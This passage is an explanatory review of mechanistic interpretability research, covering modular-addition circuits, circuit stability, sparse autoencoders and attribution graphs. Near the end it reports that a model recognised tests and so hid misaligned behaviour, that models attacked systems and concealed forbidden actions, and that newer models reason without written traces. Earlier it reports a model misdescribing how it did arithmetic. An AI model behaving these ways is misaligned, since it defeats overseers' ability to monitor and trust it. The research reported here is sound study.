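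Knowing the finished mechanism also helped Nanda and colleagues explain an odd feature of training called grokking. The network soon answered every training question correctly, but it did badly on new ones until it suddenly improved after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers measured how much saved copies of the network from earlier in training relied on the five frequencies. The wave mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400, but memorised answers had hidden it. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, then removed the memorised answers, and performance on new questions jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely. The measurement works only in hindsight, because the researchers had to know the final frequencies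 before they could look for them in earlier copies, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same thing in networks with other seeds, sizes and moduli. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that fairly small changes to a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm. They called the method of adding angles the "clock" and described a second method, the "pizza".

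A pizza network also puts the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, in a direction halfway between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the thin slice, like a slice of pizza, that the midpoint falls in. The scores are the clock's scores with an extra factor:

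$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The factor shrinks as the two points move apart, and when they are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and belongs to no slice. The numbers 40 and 30 are a hard case. They are almost opposite on the circles with frequencies 15 and 3, where the factor is 0.13 and 0.03, but on the circle with frequency 17 it is 0.93. Nearly all of the score comes from that one circle, and the correct answer leads by only 0.16, compared with 1.06 for a clock. Pizza networks can still answer correctly because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

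Two tests distinguish the algorithms. The first compares how the score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. Averaging treats the inputs alike, so the responses should match in a pizza network. Their similarity was 99% in a pizza network and 33% in a clock network. The second test measures whether the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, as it should only in a pizza network. On a scale from 0 (depends entirely on distance) to 1 (does not depend on distance), the pizza network was at 0.17 and the clock network at 0.85.

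Attention mattered most. This part of the transformer carries information between positions in the input, with strengths that depend on the input, and Zhong and colleagues could turn it down gradually. Networks with strong attention mostly became clocks and those with weak attention mostly became pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had numbers arranged in clean circles, and some of the others had lines or looping curves that Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

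Neither group had explained how the ordinary neurons, which come after attention, did their part. Nanda and colleagues knew what went into these neurons and what came out, and Zhong and colleagues had checked the pizza's by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for pizza networks. The midpoint's direction is at half the combined angle, so the neurons have to double it. Each neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise, a function called ReLU. Each responds to a wave shifted by its own angle $\phi$, called its phase, and passes its result on with a shift of almost exactly $2\phi$. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum would be an integral that can be solved exactly:

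$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the clock's score, apart from the constant. A real network has a few hundred neurons, and each contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues confirmed this in another 150 transformers. The phase of any particular neuron therefore hardly matters, as long as the randomly assigned phases together cover the circle well enough.

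### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza mechanisms both carry out one abstract algorithm, a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This matters because, if the two are unrelated, explaining one network reveals little about other networks trained on the same task.

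The theorem says that several small remainders can determine a large one. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders of a number between 0 and 90 on division by 7 and by 13 determine the number. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be on the list 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and also on the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both. Mathematicians call such evenly spaced lists cosets.

A wave can represent a coset exactly if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same height at all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. But 59 is prime and has no exact cosets apart from single numbers and the whole set. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset. For frequency $f$ and modulus $n$, the step size $d$ is the number that satisfies

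$$d \cdot \frac{f}{\gcd(f,n)} \equiv 1 \pmod{\frac{n}{\gcd(f,n)}}$$

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. An approximate coset around $c$ is the set of numbers that a few steps of size $d$ in either direction can reach:

$$\{c-k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\}$$

For modulus 59 and frequency 15, the step size is 4, because 4 × 15 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59. The approximate coset around 11 contains 7 and 15, then 3 and 19, and so on. The wave of frequency 15 is nearly as high at these numbers as at 11. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer only roughly, in this case to 11 or a number a few steps of 4 away, and adding up the waves finds the one number that fits all the frequencies.

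How many clues are enough? Suppose a network has $m$ frequencies and chance picks each of them. By an approximate argument, McCracken and colleagues conclude that with probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer outscores every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta \approx 0.156$, this reduces to $m > \ln n$, which requires five frequencies for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,000. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically, for moduli from single digits to several thousand. Chance is part of the explanation here because a few randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough, so runs can use different frequencies and all succeed.

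McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks on addition modulo 59 for each combination of three designs (clock-type transformers, pizza-type transformers and plain networks without attention) and four widths. They trained 5,000 more on addition modulo 66, and used 100,000 seeds for plain networks on moduli 89 and 91. They also varied depth from one to four layers over a wide grid of training settings, with ten seeds at each point. Then they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, and counted a point as a success only if all ten networks stayed 100% accurate. Most points met this standard, but in the deeper layers of transformers the formulas needed waves in $a+b$ as well as simple waves in $a$ and $b$.

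They also explained the looping curves. The network contains circles of different frequencies, and the curves appear when a plot takes one axis from a circle of one frequency and the other axis from a circle of another.

The claim of a single algorithm is weaker than it sounds in one respect. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they also point out that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies the theorem. For example, a wave of frequency 15 is above zero at 29 of the 59 numbers, and the definition of an approximate coset is loose enough to count all 29 as one. The theorem therefore adds little to the more substantial finding, which comes from the experiments, that the neurons are waves.

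Some of the same researchers continued this work in Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published clock network and looked at all neurons of one frequency together. The inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc. Adding two points on a circle produces this shape, and everyone had taken it to be the sign of a pizza. The team then recorded, for hundreds of trained networks, which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most. On a scale where zero means no difference, clock-type and pizza-type transformers differed by about 0.02, while each differed by about 0.1 from a plain network that adds its inputs. The team concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

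If they are right, part of the best-known mechanistic account in the field was wrong, even though it had passed demanding tests. The circles and the final sum of waves have held up, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found numbers arranged in circles. The account of the steps in between has changed, and an explanation must also get those steps right to meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness. The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores also remains. Whether it makes two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. If one person adds a column of figures from the top and another adds it from the bottom, most of us would say they use the same method.

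### What the seed decides

The seed determines which frequencies a network uses, and it also affects how many there are, which neurons use each one, and the neurons' phases. Over the 100,000 seeds, every frequency appeared about equally often, for both the prime modulus 89 and the composite modulus 91. The phases formed a regular grid in about half of the cases McCracken and colleagues examined and looked haphazard in the rest, and nobody knows why. About a quarter of runs also had a few neurons that mix several frequencies. Deleting these neurons barely changed accuracy in the one network where the researchers tried it.

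The wave-shaped neurons in the first layer and the peak where the waves line up appear whatever the seed. The number of frequencies depends more on the network's design than on the seed. A network with one layer and no learned arrangement of its inputs uses every available frequency, which means 29 for modulus 59. Adding a layer or a learned arrangement reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

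The choice of frequency makes so little difference because, for a prime modulus, relabeling the numbers can turn a wave of any frequency into a wave of any other without changing the task. With modulus 59, for example, we can relabel 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, wrapping around at 59, as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sums still come out right under the new labels, and a wave of frequency 15 becomes a wave of frequency 1. A network that uses frequency 15 is therefore doing the same computation as one that uses frequency 1, with the numbers relabeled.

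However, relabelling changes all of a network's frequencies at once and preserves the relations between them, so a frequency that is double another stays double. Waves related in this way tend to boost the same wrong answers, and the networks mostly avoid such combinations. Modulo 91, for example, a network that had frequency 2 was less likely to have 1 or 4. Factors of the modulus can matter too. Modulo 66, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, though modulo 91 they showed no such preference. The choice of frequencies is therefore left to chance mostly where the options are equivalent.

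### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Calling an account "near-complete" is a judgement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how good an explanation is. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the network works can write a shorter proof by skipping most of the cases. The shorter the proof and the higher the accuracy it guarantees, the better the explanation behind it.

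Gross and colleagues used a simpler task than modular addition, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their networks had attention but no ordinary neurons. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest gets most of the weight, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. They worked this out from one network and confirmed it with measurements on all 151 networks they had trained with different seeds.

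A proof can use this account to cut down the cases. There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Because of how attention mixes its inputs, a network that gives the right answer on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers in them, must also be right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters either, so the proof can assume the worst order and check only that. The number of cases then grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies along such lines and ran them on all the networks. Three of them show the trade-off:

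| Proof | Calculations needed | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network, and ignore order | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

"Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values that must still be read from the network because the explanation does not supply them. The proof in the middle row is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. That guarantee varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. An explanation that the researchers found in one network therefore supported proofs about all the networks trained from other seeds, even though their weights differed. The researchers also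 checked the method on 604 networks that picked the largest number from lists of other lengths.

The networks' true accuracy is the 99.92% in the first row. The figure in the last row falls to 70% because the shorter proof replaces parts of the network with simpler versions and has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified four sets of weights separately, each error was small, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. ARC, which funded the project, had a similar difficulty with its 16-neuron network.

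Yip and colleagues applied the measure to modular addition. By treating the neurons as rectangles under a curve, they could bound the error in the neurons' output without trying every pair of inputs, in time proportional to the number of weights. They count a bound as meaningful if it is smaller than the quantity being computed. This is a weak standard, but earlier accounts of these neurons gave no way to bound the error without trying every pair. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity, and also cites later work by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025). Gross and colleagues claim less for the proofs, and say that theirs led to no new kinds of insight into the networks.

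### A task with a clean answer

One objection is that these explanations succeed because the tasks are mathematical. Modular addition has exact answers and a centuries-old theory, so once Nanda and colleagues saw waves in the weights, they could use textbook trigonometry to work out what the waves were for. Language has no comparable theory. Nanda and colleagues concede that their task was simple and solved by a single circuit, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

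A network trained on a well-defined task can still have a mechanism that is hard to describe. Finding the second-largest of ten numbers is as well defined as modular addition, yet ARC could describe only five of the sixteen neurons in its network. The solution to modular addition is unusually regular, with hundreds of neurons that follow one formula and differ only in frequency and phase. Even so, nobody can yet say how many neurons each frequency needs.

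The objection is strongest about the role of chance. In modular addition, researchers can list the options that depend on the random seed and show that most are equivalent, but nobody has such a list for language. Two language models trained with the same recipe might differ only in ways that amount to relabelling, or one might have a mechanism that the other lacks, and no theorem establishes which is true. Much of what a language model stores is also separate facts that no formula generates, like those about balloons in Lillicrap and Kording's example. Researchers who trace circuits in language models therefore have no known algorithm to compare their findings with, and far too many possible inputs to check them all.

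## Circuits traced in GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers who trace mechanisms in language models usually start with a task narrow enough that they can define a right answer exactly. In one popular task, "greater-than", the model receives an unfinished sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to supply the next two digits, which should be 33 or higher. GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, does this well. It is tiny by today's standards, but researchers have studied its internals more closely than those of almost any other language model.

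### Finding a circuit and scoring it

A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out one task. In a transformer, its components are usually attention heads and blocks of neurons. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can carry different information. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 blocks of neurons, with about 32,000 connections among its components. A circuit for greater-than is a small subset of these connections that can do the task without the rest.

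To find one, researchers need a score for the task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, add up the probabilities that the model gives to valid endings and subtract those of the invalid ones. For a war that starts in 1732, the score is

$$Y = \sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) - \sum_{y=00}^{32} p(y)$$

Patching then shows which connections the score depends on. The researchers also run the model on a corrupted prompt, in which the war starts in 1701, so that an ending like 15 becomes acceptable. They copy the value that one connection carries in the corrupted run into the normal run and see how the score changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the importance of a connection $e$ as

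$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $x$ is the normal prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $M_e$ the value that the connection carries. Suppose the intact model scores 0.80. A connection matters a great deal if patching it lowers the score to 0.50, and hardly at all if the score only falls to 0.79.

Measuring this exactly takes two runs for every connection and prompt, or nearly 13 million runs for 200 prompts, so most researchers estimate it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes how steeply the score changes with each connection's value, for all connections at once. It then multiplies each slope by the difference between the connection's normal and corrupted values. The estimate goes wrong if the slope changes much between those two values, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between them.

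The researchers then average the results over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's score when all other connections carry their values from the corrupted prompt. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of the connections, so nearly all the connections in the network carry values computed from the wrong year.

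Hanna and others (2023) found that, in the greater-than task, attention heads carry the digits of the first year to the end of the sentence, where later blocks of neurons raise the probability of higher numbers. This account is mechanistic because it identifies parts and what they do, but it is much less detailed than the account of modular addition, which gives a formula for the output of individual neurons.

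### When the prompts change

Two teams might report different circuits for the same task because they studied networks trained from different seeds, because their analysis tools involve randomness, or because they used different prompts. Only the first reflects randomness in training. If we attribute the other differences to training too, networks look more arbitrary than they are.

Méloux and colleagues studied how the prompts and the settings researchers choose affect the circuit they find. They treat finding a circuit somewhat like running an opinion poll, because researchers want to know a connection's average importance over all prompts of a certain kind but have only a sample of those prompts.

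The importance of a connection varied a lot from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation was often close to half its mean. With the fast estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see how this affects circuits, they made 100 new prompt sets by drawing at random from the original set. A prompt could be drawn more than once, so each new set repeated some prompts and left out about 37% of the original prompts. They then searched for a circuit again with each set, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model from Meta.

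They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the greater-than task in one of the Llama models. The circuits shared three connections, so together they contained 28 + 10 − 3 = 35, and the index was 3/35, or 0.086. Yet they were about equally good: each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, and someone who had seen only one would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed.

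The averages over the models and tasks were:

| Change to the prompts | Overlap (Jaccard index) | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw from the same set | 0.561 | 44% |
| Use a new set of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 may not be as bad as it sounds, because a low figure can mean that one circuit is a trimmed version of the other. In the Llama example, another setting gave 16 connections, all of which were also in the circuit of 28, but the index for that pair is only 16/28, or 0.57. The index also counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the circuits might share a stable core even when their other connections change.

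Averaging over prompts should remove much of the noise in the scores. If the standard deviation of a connection's importance across prompts equals its mean, the average over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 7% of the mean. But a circuit search either keeps or drops each connection, and a 7% change in score is enough to move many borderline connections across the threshold.

In the Llama model from the example, the circuits for the other two tasks disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts, so they are poor explanations whether or not they are stable.

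Méloux and colleagues report results compatible with two explanations for instability. Several different circuits may explain a behaviour equally well, in which case no amount of data would single one out, or the estimates may be noisy, in which case better methods would help. They suggest that researchers redraw their prompts at least 100 times and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8.

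Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a remedy in *Certified Circuits*. They run an existing search 1,000 times, and in each run every prompt has a fixed chance, such as 60%, of being deleted. They keep a component only if it appears in nearly all runs, for instance more than 95%.

This makes it possible to prove that small changes to the prompts don't matter. If someone replaces one prompt, 60% of the runs delete it anyway and come out as before. At most 40% of the runs can change, so a component that appeared in 95% of them still appears in at least 55%, which is a majority. If someone replaces two prompts, only 36% of runs delete both, and the guarantee fails. In general, with deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

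$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The largest guarantee that Anani and colleagues report covers 59 changes. By this formula, that guarantee requires deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run, so it only works with a large set of prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for greater-than contained 1% of the connections, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit contained 4%. Both got every answer right. Many of the connections in the ordinary circuit were therefore probably there because of the particular prompts.

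But the guarantee covers only edits to the prompt set. Another search method, another kind of corrupted prompt or another training run of GPT-2 small could still lead to a different circuit. A stable circuit also isn't necessarily faithful to the network. In an image classifier, the certified circuits were 94% accurate on a set of hard pictures, while the full network was 7% accurate. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong may be useful, but it doesn't explain the network's mistakes. Each circuit was also tested only on pictures of the one kind of object it was for, so a circuit for crocodiles could have scored 100% by always answering "crocodile".

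### When the training seed changes

Some of the best evidence that a mechanism can persist when the components carrying it out change comes from studying a single network as it trains. Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose makers saved 154 copies of each model during training. In their main example, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

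In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, some attention heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Other heads pass this information to the name-mover heads, shifting their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output. Copy-suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name.

Different heads did these jobs at different points in training. One name-mover head began doing its job after about 4 billion tokens of text and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while other heads took over. In the same model, the main head for continuing sequences (12 after 11, Friday after Thursday), which the greater-than task relies on, lost this function late in training just as another head gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the name algorithm depended on the expected kinds of head. The figures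 were generally above 50% throughout, and above 70% for the last step. The same algorithm, with small differences, also appeared in models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

These comparisons cover different points in training and different model sizes, but not different training seeds. They make it plausible, but don't establish, that different seeds would also produce the same algorithm with different heads. The tasks were also simple, and Tigges and colleagues point out that harder ones may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

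In *Position*, a paper calling for a science of how training shapes models, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) collect evidence on how random seeds affect trained models. Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the attention heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word are in different layers depending on the seed. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement about what one numbered neuron detects is at the wrong level of description, and that a scientific theory should describe whatever stays the same across runs.

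The mechanism itself sometimes varies from one trained model to another. Juneja and others (2023) studied copies of a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some relied largely on the words the sentences shared, while others relied more on grammar, and the two groups lay in different valleys of the loss landscape. Li and others (2025) trained hundreds of small models and found that differences in their attention patterns correlated with differences in how they handled unfamiliar inputs. Such models can behave alike on ordinary inputs, so a researcher who explains one and assumes the others work the same way may be wrong about how they handle unfamiliar ones.

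Thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to deal successfully with highly random processes. Biderman and colleagues make this point in reply to sceptics who argue that the randomness of training makes a theory of neural networks impossible. They also point out that averaging over seeds is a decision to treat the details of each run as noise. But a particular model's mistake may depend on those details.

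### When the tool's seed changes

Single neurons in language models often respond to several apparently unrelated things, so many researchers look for better units. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activity of the first as a sum of a few items from a long list. Researchers call these items features. If $a$ is the list of values in one layer, $d_i$ the direction that stands for feature $i$ and $f_i$ how strongly the feature is active, training typically minimises

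$$\Big\lVert a - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term measures how much of the activity the features miss, and the second keeps most features at zero. People then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

The autoencoder also starts from random weights, so it has its own seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

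The model under study was the same each time, so this variation comes from the description. Two descriptions can use different features without either being wrong, but then we can't say that either set of features is what the model is really made of. If a feature appears under only one seed, that is weak evidence that the model computes with it.

A more serious problem is that sparse autoencoders also produce plausible features for untrained networks. Biderman and colleagues cite Heap and others (2025) for this finding, which comes close to seeing a pattern that isn't there. Some of the structure may come from the input text, since even random weights preserve some of its patterns. Researchers can easily check whether an explanation reflects training by comparing the trained network with its own random starting point. An explanation that fits both equally well can't be about anything that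 training produced.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic used similar features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model much larger than GPT-2 small, arrives at particular answers. Ameisen and others (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and others (2025) apply it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers began by training a stand-in for the model's blocks of neurons, with 30 million features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. Only a small fraction of the features are active on a given prompt. They then fixed the attention patterns at the values they had in the real model on that prompt, and added correction terms for whatever the features missed. With these changes, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and each feature's direct effect on another is its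 activity multiplied by a fixed strength.

An attribution graph shows these effects, from the words of the prompt through the active features to the answer. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by replacing the real model's activity for Texas with activity for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

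To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

Lindsey and others estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show the method's best results rather than its typical ones. Even in these cases, the researchers believe they captured only a small part of the mechanism.

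The gaps come partly from how the graphs are built. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another, which is sometimes what needs explaining. The correction terms stand for activity that nobody has explained. Each graph also covers a single prompt, whereas the wave account of modular addition covers every possible input. The graph for Dallas supports a reasonable guess about Chicago, but checking that guess would require tracing the Chicago prompt too.

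The stand-in is trained from a random seed, so another training run might well divide the model's activity into somewhat different features. This is one reason the tests on the real model matter. A graph of one model can't show whether a second Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained from another seed, would also use Texas as an intermediate step.

### Two laboratories change course

Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) give two broad reasons: rapid progress in AI has created new problems to work on, and the field's record so far has been mixed. They think its useful results came from very incomplete understanding, while a near-complete account still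 seems far out of reach.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and the experience strongly influenced its thinking. It judged progress by how closely an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activity with few features. This measure improved, but nobody could say what a given error implied about how well they understood the model. The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

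The team now starts from a concrete problem and measures success on a task with a clear result. Its model example is from Anthropic, whose existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to identify the full mechanism, or even a circuit, to do this.

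One commenter objected to the announcement, arguing that great discoveries seldom come from people who plan for impact, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. Another, who had criticised mechanistic interpretability for years, welcomed the change and said the outcome was entirely foreseeable. The team does not rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time, and does not want everyone to stop working on it.

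Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction, and Lindsey explained why in December 2026. A complete account has proved difficult, but much of the argument is about urgency. Developers have been able to catch many problems by reading what a model writes as it reasons. This is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

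Two of the best-equipped teams in the field have scaled back their goals, which suggests that complete accounts of large models are not close. This does not show that such accounts are impossible, because a team that needs results within 18 months would have good reason to set the project aside even if it were certain to succeed in twenty years. So far, the size and intricacy of the models have been the obstacle, and the reasons the teams give have little to do with random seeds.

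### The case that neurons are already legible

Cammarata, writing for Goodfire in October 2026, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because of superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons wherever they don't interfere. If the theory is right, what a neuron responds to is largely an accident of that packing, and researchers can interpret the network only by first separating the concepts.

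Cammarata argues that the classic evidence for this was a mistake. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image classifier, InceptionV1, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later use, but a second look showed that nothing later in the network reads the combination back out. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of them were after Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture.

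The figures for language models are preliminary. Cammarata, who counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, by its most generous measure.

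Much of the remaining mess, in his view, makes sense given how it developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it combined two unrelated things.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without training a second network to interpret them, which removes the second network's random seed as a source of chance. The original network's training seed would still determine which neuron does which job.

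The percentages are less certain than they look, as Cammarata admits, because they depend on how many of a neuron's weak responses one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. Even a perfect score would not explain how the neurons work together to reach an answer.

### Explaining by the pattern of connections

The philosopher Marcin Rabiza (2026) proposes explaining a network's behaviour by its topology, the pattern of what connects to what. This is another way to use a network's internals without knowing its full mechanism. The standard illustration is the bridges of Königsberg. In the eighteenth century, nobody could find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed that such a walk is possible only if at most two of the land areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. This fully explains why every attempt failed,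 without describing the bridges or the walkers.

Transformers allow simple explanations of this kind. Only attention carries information between positions, so the model can't use the first year in the sentence about the war to choose the last two digits unless some path from one to the other runs through an attention head. This is true of every such network, whatever its seed. A trained network's pattern of strong connections might explain more. For example, if several paths carry the same information, that would help explain why a model can lose a name-mover head and still answer "Mary".

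Such explanations leave out what the parts compute, and two networks with the same pattern of connections could do quite different things. If the pattern comes from a circuit search instead of the network's fixed design, it is only as reliable as the search. When Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompts, the circuits they found had on average little more than half their connections in common. A conclusion that depends on which connections are present would have to hold across these circuits.

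## Skills that appear in some training runs and not in others

Two networks trained with the same recipe can do equally well on sums like those in their training data, even though only one of them can add longer numbers. Tracing a circuit in that network might show how it adds, but not how often the recipe produces a network with this skill. To find that out, researchers have to train many networks and count how many can add longer numbers.

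### Sudden skills

The loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, but some skills seem to appear suddenly. Small models score close to zero on a test, while a somewhat larger one does well. Wei and others (2022) called such skills emergent and argued that they become available at particular scales. Schaeffer and others (2023) replied that many of these jumps are illusions created by how people score the tests.

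Suppose a test requires 40-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently, will answer 1.5% of the questions correctly. At 95% per digit it will answer 13% correctly, and at 99% it will answer 67%. The score jumps even though the model improves steadily at predicting each digit. Scores that give partial credit remove many such jumps, though by Schaeffer and others' own count about 8% of the most abrupt tasks in a large collection of tests stayed abrupt.

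Both sides usually relied on one training run at each model size, or on the average of a few. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers from different seeds. Their main task was addition, with numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 digits in the test. To make this feasible, they had the networks write answers backwards, starting with the units, and included hints in the training examples about which digits line up. They trained 200 networks at each size and varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately.

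At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers fairly well, others mostly failed, and few scored in between. As network size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the average over all 200 networks rose more gradually. The share of networks that got at least 20% of the sums right also rose gradually, apart from one jump between two and three layers, and so did the average score of those networks.

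### How a gradual change looks like a jump

A made-up example shows how the average and the most common score can behave so differently. Let failed runs score 10% and successful runs 90%, at every size, and let only the chance of success $p$ change. The average score is then

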